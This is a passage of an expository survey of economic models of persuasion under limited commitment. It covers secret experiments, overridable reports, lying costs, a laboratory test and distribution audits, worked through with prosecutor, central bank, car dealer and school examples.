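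The theorem also assumes that the sender can always run at least one experiment. If he sometimes cannot, a sender with state-independent preferences still gets his exact commitment payoff only if, in every state, his commitment policy leads to his least preferred action at least as often as he is unable to run an experiment. The firm's policy never leads to non-adoption when the product is good, so any chance of being unable to run an experiment rules out the exact commitment payoff. However, a 1 percent chance lowers the best attainable adoption rate only from 66.7 to 66 percent.

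### When one more test could improve a good result

Dai and colleagues reach a conclusion less favourable to the sender. In their model, the sender first runs an experiment whose result everyone sees, and may then run more in secret and choose which of those results to show. Their example is drug companies, which register some trials in advance but may run others after approval. Even legal duties to report do not fully bind these companies. Dai and colleagues cite a count of 4,209 trials required to report in 2018 and 2019, of which about 41 percent met the deadline.

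Their three-action example can be framed as a drug approval. The drug works with probability 0.2. The regulator refuses it if her posterior probability that it works is below 1/3, approves it for restricted use between 1/3 and 2/3, and approves it for general use above 2/3. The company's payoffs from these decisions are 0, 2 and 3. With commitment, the company would choose a trial that passes every effective drug and half of the ineffective ones. A pass would give a posterior of exactly 1/3, so the company would win restricted approval 60 percent of the time, for an average payoff of 1.2.

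Now suppose that half of companies can run one further trial in secret. After a pass, a company that can do so would run a conclusive trial and publish it only if the drug works, which would raise its payoff from 2 to 3. If a company published no second result, the regulator could not tell whether it had been unable to run a second trial or had run one that failed. Her posterior probability that the drug works would then fall from 1/3 to 0.2, and she would refuse the drug.

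As in Arieli and Stewart's example, the company can respond with a stricter test, but here the stricter test lowers its payoff. In the best equilibrium, only 31 percent of ineffective drugs pass the public trial. A company with a favourable result from a second trial discloses it and gets general approval. If the company discloses nothing, the regulator's belief is exactly 1/3. The company's average payoff is 1.05, compared with 0.6 under full disclosure, so the secret trial removes a quarter of what the company would gain from commitment over full disclosure.

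Dai and colleagues call a posterior credible if the sender could not do better by proving any state that it leaves possible. The posterior of 1/3 is not credible, because a company with an effective drug would gain by proving that it works. The prosecutor's posteriors of 0.5 and 0 are credible, because he already gets a conviction at 0.5 and has nothing favourable to prove at 0. Some equilibrium therefore gives him a conviction 60 percent of the time, however unsure the judge is about his secret tests.

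If the optimal experiment produces a posterior that is not credible, the result depends on how uncertain the receiver is about how many secret tests the sender can run. A sender with one extra test can copy a sender without it, then use the test to learn the state and show the result only when that helps him. In an equilibrium that gave the sender nearly his commitment payoff, each extra test would therefore tend to raise his payoff, and with enough possible numbers of tests, it would exceed the highest payoff possible in the game. So no such equilibrium exists when the receiver's uncertainty is spread widely enough. If she is nearly sure how many tests he can run, some equilibrium gives him almost his commitment payoff.

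### Why the two models disagree

Under Arieli and Stewart's main theorem, the drug company would get its full 1.2 even if it gathered all its evidence in secret, and even though the posterior of 1/3 is not credible. The public first trial does not explain the difference from Dai and colleagues' negative results, which also hold without one, provided that the sender can always run at least one experiment. It also does not matter whether the sender chooses his experiments all at once or one at a time.

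The difference comes from what the receiver may believe in each model after a disclosure she did not expect. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem uses weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which places no restriction on those beliefs. If the company unexpectedly publishes conclusive proof that its drug works, the regulator may still conclude that the drug does not work and reject it. That threat stops the company from running the conclusive trial. Dai and colleagues require the regulator to rule out any state that the evidence rules out, so she has to accept the proof.

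Arieli and Stewart also analyse equilibria in which the receiver's beliefs must be consistent with the evidence. The receiver then needs a suitable punishment for every set of states that a disclosure might fail to rule out. For senders with state-independent preferences, this condition is equivalent to credibility as Dai and colleagues define it. The two models therefore give the same results for the prosecutor and the product test, and their results for the drug company differ only if the regulator may reject proof.

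Arieli and Stewart point out that the requirement matters only because their sender can design conclusive experiments. If every experiment had to leave a little doubt, the requirement would exclude nothing. Real trials do leave doubt, but a regulator who dismissed nearly conclusive evidence would have to suspect that the company was hiding something almost as strong on the other side, and it is hard to see why she would. Dai and colleagues' answer therefore seems the better guide for a sender who could prove something more favourable than his commitment policy reveals.

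### Whether the players will reach the good equilibrium

Most of the positive results show only that some equilibrium gives the sender his commitment payoff. When guilt is continuous, the prosecutor's cutoff can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7 in equilibrium, so every conviction rate from 30 to 60 percent is an equilibrium outcome. Shishkin and colleagues prove that their seller can likewise earn any profit between the full-revelation level and that of his best equilibrium. The standard tests for implausible beliefs do not exclude any of the equilibria they construct.

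The sender faces less of this uncertainty when he can commit. A prosecutor who orders a test slightly more accurate than the optimal one makes the judge strictly prefer to convict, so he wins a conviction almost 60 percent of the time without relying on her to break ties in his favour. With evidence alone, he also needs her to accept "at least 0.4" as sufficient and to treat any weaker claim with suspicion.

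The choice of equilibrium can matter for policy. Since 2008, US law has barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results. Ali and colleagues show that letting customers disclose these results could bring them close to the best outcome possible under any information structure, or leave them worse off than a ban. In the monopoly example, a refinement that favours truthful disclosure selects the equilibria in which every worthwhile sale takes place, but does not determine how the buyer and the monopolist divide the gains.

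Dai and colleagues' negative results are firmer than their positive results for an uncertain receiver, because only the negative results hold in every equilibrium. If the sender might be able to run any number of secret tests, there is always an equilibrium in which he reveals everything at the start, even if testing or disclosure has a small cost.

In one case, the sender gets his commitment payoff in every equilibrium: when the receiver knows exactly how many secret tests he can run. If she knows that he can run three, he can follow the public experiment with three uninformative tests and show her all the results. She then knows that he has hidden nothing, although he never promised to report everything.

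## Promises that the sender may secretly override

In the model of Dai and colleagues, a sender who runs secret tests can hide the results but cannot forge them. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) and *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (Min, 2021) study a sender who can sometimes replace the message. He publicly announces an information structure. With probability χ, the message comes from that structure. Otherwise, he learns the state and sends whatever message he likes. The receiver knows the announced structure and χ, but she can't tell whether a given message came from the structure or was chosen by the sender.

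The sender can override the reporting process with probability 1 − χ, so χ measures how reliable the process is. At χ = 1 the sender has full commitment, and at χ = 0 his messages are cheap talk.

### The prosecutor with an override

Suppose χ is 0.8, so the prosecutor can replace the test result in 20 of every 100 cases. He reports "guilty" in all 20, including the 14 in which the defendant is innocent. If he announced the usual test, which implicates 3/7 of innocent defendants, the results he did not replace would implicate another 24 innocent defendants. The judge would then hear "guilty" about 38 innocent defendants and 30 guilty ones, so she would acquit.

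The prosecutor therefore announces a more accurate test, with a false-positive rate of 2/7. This test implicates 16 innocent defendants, and the 14 overrides bring the total to 30. The judge's posterior after "guilty" is again 0.5, and the prosecutor still wins 60 percent of his cases.

At reliability χ, the prosecutor's best false-positive rate is 1 − 4/(7χ), which reaches zero at χ = 4/7, or about 0.571. The announced test is then perfect, and all 30 wrongful convictions come from overrides. If χ is any lower, the judge acquits everyone, because overrides produce too many false guilty reports even when the announced test is perfect. A drop in reliability from 0.58 to 0.57 therefore cuts the prosecutor's conviction rate from 60 percent to zero, but the judge still gets 70 of 100 verdicts right.

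Lipnowski and colleagues extend their results to reliability that varies with the state. In the prosecutor's case, only overrides involving innocent defendants matter, because he would report guilty defendants as guilty anyway. If he overrode 32 cases in 100, all involving innocent defendants, the judge would stop convicting, even though the average reliability of 0.68 is well above 4/7.

### A central bank under pressure

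In the main example in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a country's leader wants a firm, the receiver, to invest as much as possible. The firm has three options, and its profit depends on whether the economy is good or bad, which are equally likely.

| Investment | Profit in a good economy | Profit in a bad economy | Best when the probability of a good economy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 0 | 0 | below 1/4 |
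| Small (1) | 3/4 | −1/4 | between 1/4 and 3/4 |
| Large (2) | 1 | −1 | above 3/4 |

The leader commissions a report from the central bank and publicly chooses its data and methods. With probability χ, the bank publishes the report's actual findings. Otherwise, it gives in to pressure and publishes what the leader wants.

With full commitment, the leader commissions a report that is right three times in four. The firm's posterior is 3/4 after good news and 1/4 after bad news. At both beliefs the firm is indifferent between two investments and chooses the larger, so it invests 3/2 on average. Its expected profit is 1/4, the same as without a report.

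If χ falls to 2/3, the same report gives the firm a posterior of only 5/8 after good news, because the leader overrides the report with good news a third of the time. The firm then makes a small investment whatever it hears. The leader does better with a report that always identifies the state of the economy. The firm then always hears good news when the economy is good, and hears it a third of the time when the economy is bad, because the leader overrides the report that often. Its posterior after good news is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4, so it makes the large investment. This happens two-thirds of the time, and otherwise the firm invests nothing, so the average investment is 4/3.

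| Reliability χ | Firm's possible posteriors | Average investment | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 to 1 | 1/4 and 3/4 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0, 1/4 and 3/4 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 0 and 3/4 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| below 2/3 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Between 2/3 and 3/4, the leader's payoff is 2χ and the firm's profit is 1 − χ.

### Reading the payoff from a capped graph

For reliabilities between 0 and 1, Lipnowski and colleagues combine the concave envelope, which gives the sender's best payoff under full commitment, with the quasiconcave envelope used for cheap talk. Their method applies to senders whose preferences do not depend on the state.

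When the sender overrides the rule, he sends only the messages that give him his highest payoff. These messages all give him the same payoff, as messages in cheap talk must, so that payoff is at most the value of the quasiconcave envelope at their average posterior, γ.

The announced rule may also produce less favourable messages, which the sender never sends when he overrides it. These can differ in value, as they can under full commitment, so he can use the sloping lines of a concave envelope. But none of them can be worth more than the favourable messages, or he would send it when he overrides the rule. We therefore cap the value function at the payoff from the favourable messages and draw the concave envelope of the capped function. Its height at β, the average posterior of the less favourable messages, is their average value.

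If the less favourable messages have total probability k, the sender's payoff is

(1 − k) × (quasiconcave envelope at γ) + k × (capped concave envelope at β).

He chooses β, γ and k to make this as large as possible, subject to two conditions. First, the posteriors must average to the prior, so kβ + (1 − k)γ must equal the prior. Second, favourable messages must be frequent enough to include all his overrides, so for each state, the joint probability of that state and a favourable message must be at least (1 − χ) times the state's prior probability. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that some equilibrium attains this maximum.

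At χ = 0.7, for example, the leader overrides the report in 30 percent of cases, and the economy is bad in half of them. The probability that the economy is bad and the firm receives good news is therefore at least 0.15. For the firm's posterior after good news to be 3/4, these cases can make up only a quarter of all good news, so good news must have a probability of at least 0.6. If that probability is 0.6, the other messages have an average posterior of (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.75)/0.4 = 1/8. The envelope rises from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 1/4, so its height at 1/8 is 0.5. The leader's payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4.

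The cap makes no difference there, because good news already gives the leader his highest possible payoff. It does matter for the think tank that prefers reform 2. With full commitment, the think tank gets 5/3 by recommending reform 2 in a third of the cases in which reform 1 is the good one. Overrides can supply these false recommendations as long as χ is at least 2/3. At χ = 0.6 overrides are too frequent, and the lawmaker would not pass reform 2 every time the think tank recommended it. An override can then give the think tank at most 1. No message from the announced rule can be worth 2 either, since the think tank would send that message whenever it could override the rule. Once the value function is capped at 1, its concave envelope is flat, and the think tank gets 1, as in cheap talk.

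### How the firm gains from a weaker bank

The firm earns more at χ = 2/3 than at χ = 1 because the leader has to commission a more accurate report. Under full commitment, his bad news is deliberately vague and leaves a 1/4 chance that the economy is good, which is just enough for the firm to still make a small investment. At χ = 2/3, overrides make good news less credible. To compensate, he commissions a report from which the firm sometimes learns for certain that the economy is bad. If he kept his original report at χ = 2/3, the firm's profit would stay at 1/4, so the overrides alone do not help the firm.

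Lipnowski and colleagues call this effect productive mistrust. It cannot occur in the prosecutor's case, because under full commitment his unfavourable message already proves innocence, so he cannot make it more informative. They show that in typical games where a committed sender would sometimes do better by keeping his bad news vague, the receiver gets a strictly higher payoff from a less reliable sender at some priors and levels of reliability. With more than two states, the receiver can do better with no commitment than with full commitment.

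Lower reliability never raises the sender's payoff in his best equilibrium, because a more reliable sender can imitate a less reliable one by writing the overrides into the announced rule.

### Why trust can collapse suddenly

When χ falls just below 2/3, the leader's payoff drops from 4/3 to 1 and the firm's profit from 1/3 to 1/4. At higher values of χ, the leader can offset a small loss of reliability by making the report more accurate. At 2/3 the report is already fully accurate, so if reliability falls any further, the firm no longer finds good news convincing enough to make a large investment.

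Such drops are common in this model. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that a drop occurs at some prior and some level of reliability unless revealing the truth would give the sender his best feasible payoff in every state, in which case commitment has no value.

A drop right at χ = 1 is much rarer. Whatever the prior, a small enough chance of an override does not cause one if the receiver can be willing to take the sender's favourite action without ruling out any state. The exact condition is slightly weaker, but the judge who convicts only when she is certain of guilt does not meet even that, so any chance of an override leaves the prosecutor with no convictions.

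The override probability may have to be very small, though. If the judge convicts at a posterior of q, the prosecutor needs a reliability of at least (q − 0.3)/(0.7q). For q = 0.9 that is about 0.952, so the judge stops convicting if the prosecutor can override more than about 5 percent of results. For q = 0.99, the limit is below half a percent. Persuading a strict judge therefore requires a far more reliable reporting process than persuading a lenient one, although the commitment payoff is technically robust for both.

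### When the sender cannot choose the equilibrium

These results describe the sender's best equilibrium. A sender whose promises are doubtful may also be unable to steer the receiver towards that equilibrium. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) addresses this problem.

The analysis begins with full commitment but drops the assumption that the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour. In a variant of the courtroom example, the judge can sentence a guilty defendant to life in prison or to death and is indifferent between the two. The prosecutor prefers life in prison to acquittal, and acquittal to death. If the judge chooses death when indifferent, the prosecutor does best to reveal nothing.

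This problem is rare in games with finitely many states and actions. If every action that is ever best for the receiver is her only best action at some belief, the sender gets his commitment payoff in every equilibrium. The condition fails for the judge with two equivalent sentences but holds for the ordinary judge, so the prosecutor can persuade the ordinary judge with a slightly more accurate test.

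Lipnowski and colleagues allow overrides by a sender whose preferences do not depend on the state. As the chance of an override approaches zero, his lowest equilibrium payoff approaches the lowest one under full commitment. For almost all receiver preferences, therefore, a small chance of an override reduces his payoff only slightly in any equilibrium.

At lower reliabilities, the choice of equilibrium can matter a great deal. In the prosecutor example with χ = 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 2/7, if the judge ignores every report, the prosecutor has no reason to prefer one report over another when he overrides a result. He might as well say "innocent" about guilty defendants and "guilty" about innocent ones. He then reports "guilty" for only 24 guilty defendants and for 30 innocent ones, so the judge is right to acquit.

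He can rule this out by announcing a test that implicates just under 18 percent of innocent defendants. Together, the test and the overrides then implicate slightly fewer than 24 innocent people, so the judge convicts regardless of what she thinks he reports about guilty defendants when he overrides the test. This guarantees him a conviction rate of almost 54 percent. At χ = 0.99 the same approach guarantees nearly 60 percent, but when χ is below 0.7 there is always an equilibrium in which he gets no convictions.

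### The biased adviser with an override

The head of department with a bias of 0.08 would reveal everything under full commitment, which is better for both sides than cheap talk. Min shows that partial commitment also lets both sides do strictly better than in the best cheap-talk equilibrium, whatever the size of the bias. The rules that achieve this can involve telling the truth or adding pure noise.

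Suppose χ is 0.8 and the department head announces a rule of saying only whether the need is above or below 0.5. When he can override the rule, he says "above" for any need greater than about 0.41. The receiver allows for this and sets the budget at 0.74 after "above" and 0.24 after "below". Compared with the three-interval cheap-talk equilibrium, her expected loss falls from 0.0263 to about 0.0215, and his falls from 0.0327 to 0.0279. Even when χ is 0.5, her loss under the same announced rule is only about 0.023.

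Two categories do better here than three do in cheap talk because the rule usually divides the states in half, whereas the boundary between two cheap-talk categories has to be at 0.34.

### When lying has a price

In some models, the sender can override his promise only some of the time, but faces no penalty when he does. In others, he can always misreport but incurs a penalty for doing so, and the results depend on exactly what is penalized.

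*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a cost of lying that depends on the true state and the literal claim. This cost might come from random audits with penalties, the work of falsifying accounts or a dislike of lying. Suppose the department head loses x² when he exaggerates his needs by x, on the same scale as his loss from a wrong budget. Except in the lowest states, he then exaggerates by close to 0.08, and the receiver subtracts that amount. Unlike in cheap talk, her correction does not lead him to exaggerate more, because at 0.08 the marginal cost of a larger lie equals the marginal gain from a larger budget.

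The sender cannot claim more than 1, so every department that needs more than about 0.89 claims to need 1. The receiver learns every lower need exactly, and her loss is about 0.0001. His loss, including the part that comes from exaggerating, is about 0.012, still far below the 0.0327 he loses in cheap talk. He would avoid that part if he could agree to tell the truth, but if he told the truth without such an agreement, she would still subtract 0.08 from his claim.

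Kartik shows that reports approach the truth as the penalty for lying grows. For the prosecutor, that would mean convicting only the 30 percent of defendants who are guilty. A very high penalty therefore does not give him the 60 percent conviction rate he gets with commitment, because that policy requires him to call some innocent defendants guilty.

In *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021), the sender says how likely each state is and incurs a penalty if his claims do not match the actual frequencies. The receiver does not see how he produces these claims. The paper's example is the property website Redfin, which labelled homes "hot" if it gave them at least a 70 percent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya tracked 2,150 hot homes in and around Chicago and found that 53.1 percent had received one.

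Under this kind of cost, the prosecutor can say "50 percent likely to be guilty" about all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones at no cost, because the claim is accurate. Adding another innocent defendant to the group gains him a conviction but makes the claim less accurate. Suppose a conviction is worth 1 and his cost is λ times the average gap between his claims and the true frequencies. Each added defendant then costs him λ/2, so he keeps to the commitment policy if λ is at least 2. Guo and Shmaya prove that, barring coincidences among the payoffs, a high enough cost of miscalibration gives senders their commitment payoff. When the cost is low, the sender makes more extreme claims than he would under commitment, and the receiver acts on the favourable ones only some of the time.

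Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, argue that a lie nobody believes should cost the sender nothing. In their model, the cost of sending an unexpected message depends on how far the receiver's resulting belief is from the one the expected message would have produced. Suppose this cost is c times the difference between the two beliefs, and the judge's posterior probability of guilt is p after an accusation and 0 after the prosecutor clears the defendant. A prosecutor who accuses a defendant he was supposed to clear gains 1 and incurs a cost of cp, so he is willing to keep his promise only if p is at least 1/c.

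| Cost of deception, c | Posterior after an accusation | Conviction rate | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2/3 | 45% | 85 |
| 2 or more | 1/2 | 60% | 70 |

The table assumes that the judge convicts after every accusation. The prosecutor's conviction rate rises steadily with the cost of deception here, whereas in the override model it jumps from zero to 60 percent. Over this range, the judge does better when this cost is lower, because a prosecutor who is more tempted to deceive her has to make his accusations more accurate. For the biased adviser, Eilat and Neeman find that a higher cost of deception works like a smaller bias.

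In *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Messages*, Anh Nguyen and Teck Yong Tan let the sender announce a test publicly, see the result privately and alter it at a cost. They give conditions under which he reports truthfully, and they measure his lack of commitment by the cost of sustaining the beliefs he wants to produce. In the prosecutor example, the usual test returns "guilty" for 3/7 of innocent defendants. It works without a promise to report the result truthfully if changing "innocent" to "guilty" costs the prosecutor at least as much as a conviction is worth to him.

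### Senders in a laboratory

Fréchette and colleagues used the override model directly in their urn experiment. After publishing his rule, the sender learned the colour of the ball and could revise his report in secret. The computer used the published rule with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, and both players knew this probability. Each subject took part in one of six treatments, three of which allowed lying, and played 25 rounds with changing partners. The analysis covers the last ten rounds.

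The override model explains why commitment should have opposite effects depending on whether the sender can lie. A sender who can lie conveys nothing when reliability is below 1/2, for the same reason that the prosecutor conveys nothing when it is below 4/7.

Without commitment, a sender who can't lie shows every red ball, so silence means blue. With commitment, he can promise to stay silent about red balls as well, so that silence can persuade the receiver to guess red. At a reliability of 80 percent, he can secretly revise his message 20 percent of the time. His best rule is then to promise silence about every red ball and a quarter of the blue ones. When he can revise, he shows red balls and stays silent about blue ones. Overall, silence comes equally often from red and blue balls, and the receiver guesses red. Silence can persuade the receiver only if the reliability is at least 2/3.

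The table again measures information by the correlation between the ball's colour and a perfect Bayesian's guess.

| Reliability | Can lie: predicted | Can lie: observed | Cannot lie: predicted | Cannot lie: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Both trends were in the predicted direction, but the one for senders who could not lie was weak. Their correlation fell by only about a quarter of the predicted amount, and the difference between 20 and 80 percent was not statistically significant.

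The clearest evidence that senders understood commitment comes from comparing their published rules with their secret revisions at 80 percent reliability. Senders who could lie promised to report some blue balls honestly, then broke that promise in their revisions, so the correlation fell from 0.43 under the published rules to 0.02 under the revisions. Among senders who could not lie, it rose from 0.83 to 0.99 because they revealed red balls they had promised to keep quiet about.

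Receivers also took reliability into account. With full commitment, they guessed red 40 percentage points more often when the published rule made a "red" message good evidence than when it did not. At 20 percent reliability, the difference was 6 points.

About a third of the strategies at 80 percent reliability came from "commitment blind" senders, who planned as if nothing bound them. Those who could lie said "red" about every ball, so the receiver learned nothing from the message, while those who could not lie showed every red ball, which let her work out the color of any ball. The same mistake therefore made the first group less informative than predicted and the second group more informative. A dislike of lying would not explain this, since it should have made the senders who could lie more informative than predicted.

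Mistakes by receivers explain less. Fréchette and colleagues estimated how senders should have responded to the receivers they actually faced, and those responses account for only 35 percent of the gap between the two full-commitment treatments. A statistical model that includes senders' typical strategies reproduces 70 to 80 percent of the gap, partly because it takes those strategies from the same data. The experiment cannot show why some senders ignored commitment. They may have misunderstood it, misjudged the receivers or published what they expected to do later.

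The treatments are well above or below the predicted thresholds, so they show that trust depends on reliability but not how suddenly trust disappears. They also could not have detected productive mistrust. In the working-paper version, Fréchette and colleagues caution that their predictions about commitment depend on having two states and two actions. The firm in the central bank example has three options, and it learns more when the bank is somewhat less reliable.

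## Audits that see only how often each message is sent

An employer who reads one transcript can't check whether the student deserved the grades. But many universities publish the share of students who get each grade, and rating agencies publish the distribution of their ratings. If a university announced a certain mix of grades and then gave everyone an A, employers would notice, but they wouldn't notice if it gave the same number of As to different students.

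In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study a receiver in this position. Her distribution audit shows how often the sender uses each message but not which states produced it. The sender can change any of his messages as long as the total for each message stays the same, whereas a sender with an occasional override can replace only some of his.

Let λ(ω, m) be the probability that the state is ω and the message is m, let σ(m) be the receiver's action after m, and let u be the sender's payoff. The sender's expected payoff is the sum of λ(ω, m) × u(ω, σ(m)) over all states and messages. The pair (λ, σ) is credible if, given σ, no other λ′ with the same probability of each state and of each message gives the sender a higher expected payoff. Lin and Liu also require σ to be the receiver's best response to λ. Babbling always meets both conditions.

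### A car dealer and a school

Both of Lin and Liu's introductory examples use the numbers from the prosecutor example. Of every 100 cases, 30 are good, and the receiver responds favourably if her posterior that the case is good is at least 0.5. With full commitment, each sender would send a favourable message for all 30 good cases and 30 of the 70 bad ones.

The first sender is a used-car dealer who gets 2 for every car he sells. He values an unsold good car at 1 and an unsold bad car at 0. Under the commitment policy, he sells 60 cars and gets 120. But if buyers see only that 60 cars passed his inspection and 40 failed, he can fail all 30 good cars and pass 60 bad ones. As long as buyers trust a pass, he still sells 60 cars and also keeps the 30 good ones, for a total of 150. Buyers can work this out, so a pass does not persuade them.

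No other policy would let him sell a car. If some message led to a sale, at least half the cars with that message would be good. Only 30 percent of cars are good, so some bad cars would have to carry another message that led to no sale. The dealer could then swap the messages of a good car with the first message and a bad car with the second, and gain 1. He therefore sells nothing and gets 30, although he would get 60 if he could commit to revealing every car's quality.

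The second sender is a school that gets 2 for placing a strong student and 1 for placing a weak one. If it took an A from a strong student and gave it to a weak one, it would lose 1. The school therefore keeps to the commitment policy, and employers hire 60 of every 100 students.

In effect, the audit leaves the sender with a fixed supply of favourable messages, which he uses where they are worth most to him.

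| Sender | Worth of a favourable message in a good case | Worth in a bad case | Gain from moving it from good to bad | Favourable decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car dealer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| School | 2 | 1 | −1 | 60 |
| Prosecutor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60 |

### Why the prosecutor keeps his 60 percent

The prosecutor cannot gain by swapping an innocent defendant for a guilty one, because a conviction is worth the same to him either way. Lin and Liu show that every policy is credible when the sender's preferences do not depend on the state. Such a sender gets his full commitment payoff as long as the receiver can see how often he sends each message. The think tank, for example, gets 5/3, compared with 1 from cheap talk.

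The sender does not have to promise to keep to those frequencies. Lin and Liu also analyse a game in which he may choose any policy and the receiver sees the resulting message frequencies. If the prosecutor accuses 70 defendants in 100 instead of 60, the judge can treat all his reports as uninformative and acquit everyone. The equilibria of this game are the credible policies that give the sender at least the lowest payoff he could get if the receiver had no information.

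However, the prosecutor has no reason to prefer the promised policy to many others that look the same to the judge.

| Whom he accuses, per 100 defendants | Accusations | Correct verdicts if the judge believes him |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty and 30 innocent, as promised | 60 | 70 |
| 60 chosen at random | 60 | 46 |
| 60 innocent | 60 | 10 |

All three give him 60 convictions. If examining the evidence took any effort, he would rather choose 60 names at random, and the judge would then be wrong to convict. If he slightly preferred convicting the innocent to convicting the guilty, he would be in the car dealer's position and win no convictions. If he slightly preferred convicting the guilty, he would be in the school's position and have a reason to keep to the policy. The audit therefore works if the prosecutor cares at least a little about the truth, but no one can tell from the frequencies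 whether he does.

### Cycles of swaps

With two states and two actions, it is enough to check whether the sender gains by swapping the messages sent in two cases. With more, he may gain only from a longer chain of swaps. Suppose a staffing agency labels candidates as engineers, designers or analysts, and employers hire them by label. Compared with honest labels, the agency gains 1 when it labels an engineer as a designer, a designer as an analyst, or an analyst as an engineer. It loses 2 on each of the reverse mistakes. If it swaps the labels of two candidates of different types, it therefore loses 1 overall. But if it takes one candidate of each type and labels the engineer as a designer, the designer as an analyst and the analyst as an engineer, it gains 3, so honest labelling is not credible.

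Lin and Liu's main theorem is that a policy is credible exactly when no such cycle is profitable. Take any list of state-action pairs that occur under the policy, (ω₁, a₁), …, (ωₙ, aₙ). The condition, called cyclical monotonicity, is

u(ω₁, a₁) + u(ω₂, a₂) + … + u(ωₙ, aₙ) ≥ u(ω₁, a₂) + u(ω₂, a₃) + … + u(ωₙ, a₁).

Ruling out profitable cycles is necessary because a cycle doesn't change how many times each message is sent, so the receiver cannot detect it. It is also sufficient, because any undetectable change rearranges the messages among the cases, and every rearrangement can be split into separate cycles. If a rearrangement is profitable, at least one of its cycles must be profitable too.

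Jean-Charles Rochet found the same condition in 1987 while studying when payments can induce people to reveal what they know. A policy satisfies it if the messages could be priced so that the sender would choose to send them as promised. At a price of 1 per A, the school would buy one for every strong student and would be indifferent to buying one for a weak student. No price would make the dealer buy passes for all his good cars and only some of his bad ones, because a pass is worth more to him on a bad car.

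### Whether both sides' stakes rise together

The school and the employer both gain more from a hire when the student is stronger. As a car's quality rises, the buyer gains more from a sale but the dealer gains less. Lin and Liu prove that when the two sides' gains move in opposite directions, as with the car, no useful communication is credible, however many states and actions there are. When the gains move together and the receiver has two actions, the sender can always get his commitment payoff.

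With more than two actions, stakes that rise together do not guarantee that the sender can gain from communicating. In one of Lin and Liu's examples, the state is high with probability 0.6 and the receiver has four actions. The sender likes the two middle actions, which the receiver takes when she is unsure. With commitment, he would produce posteriors of 0.25 and 0.75 and get about 0.84, compared with 0.80 if he said nothing. But both messages then cover high and low states, and he would gain by swapping cases between them so that more high states led to the higher action and more low states to the lower one. He would stop only when one of the messages identified the state for certain, and the receiver would respond to that message with an extreme action that he dislikes. He therefore does no better than by staying silent.

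Lin and Liu show that a sender whose stakes rise with the receiver's can always gain from credible persuasion if he prefers revealing everything to revealing nothing. The head of department with a bias of 0.08 is such a sender. Suppose he reports on many budgets, and the receiver can see whether his reports are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the needs are. He can then exaggerate one need only by understating another. If he swaps his reports on needs of 0.3 and 0.5, his total loss on the two rises by 2 × 0.2² = 0.08.

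The audit fixes the sender's average report at 0.5, so, unlike the prosecutor, he strictly prefers to tell the truth. Both sides therefore do as well as they would under full commitment.

### Used cars with a market price

The price is fixed in the dealer example, but Lin and Liu also study George Akerlof's 1970 market for lemons, where buyers bid according to what they believe. Suppose half of a seller's cars are good. A good car is worth $10,000 to him and $12,000 to buyers, and a bad one is worth $2,000 to him and $3,000 to buyers. Without information, buyers would pay at most $7,500 for an average car, so he would keep the good ones. Buyers expect this and offer only $3,000.

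A seller with commitment would reveal the quality of every car and sell them all. If buyers can check only how many cars he labels good, he can swap the labels on a good car and a bad one. He then sells the bad car for $12,000 and keeps the good one, worth $10,000 to him, for a total of $22,000. Selling both honestly would bring him $15,000. Lin and Liu prove that no credible disclosure gives the seller in this market more than his best equilibrium without disclosure. The abstract of the journal version, Lin and Liu (2024), gives the same definition of credibility and the same results on cycles, state-independent preferences and lemons.

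### Quotas on messages

These results assume there are so many cases that exactly 30 percent are always good, but in a real class the number of strong students varies. Lin and Liu replace the audit with quotas, which fix how many times the sender must use each message in a random sample. If both sides have strict incentives to follow a policy, a policy close to it survives when the sample is large enough.

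Suppose a school has to give exactly six As in a class of ten, and each employer sees one student's grade. The school gives the As to strong students first. Occasionally more than six students are strong, so on average strong students get only 2.99 of the six As. An employer who sees an A therefore believes the student is strong with probability 0.498, which is just too low to hire. If the school gives five As instead, the probability is 0.59, and employers hire half the class. In a class of 100, the school can give 59 As and employers will still hire the students who get them.

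Economists had already used quotas to get honest reports from groups. In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) consider people who face many similar decisions and know their own preferences. In one example, two people choose between two options on each issue, and each feels strongly about half the issues and mildly about the rest. With a single issue, both would claim to feel strongly. If each may make that claim on only half the issues, each does best to save it for the ones he does feel strongly about.

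Jackson and Sonnenschein show that as the number of decisions grows, the share of cases in which the quotas force people to misreport shrinks toward zero, and every equilibrium gives people nearly the intended payoffs. The intended decisions must be efficient, meaning that no other rule would make someone better off on average without making anyone else worse off. Otherwise people might gain by exchanging their reports, as the car dealer does. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) correct the definition of approximate truthfulness by loosening one bound, but the theorem still holds.

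A ranking works as a quota that no one has to enforce, because the sender can use each place only once. Chakraborty and Harbaugh studied such rankings in 2007. If the department head ranks N budgets by need, he has no reason to rank them falsely, whatever his bias. The receiver sets the budget ranked i-th from the bottom at i/(N + 1), and her average loss per budget is 1/(6(N + 1)). This loss is 0.0238 with six budgets, already less than in the best cheap-talk equilibrium for a single budget, and below 0.002 with 100.

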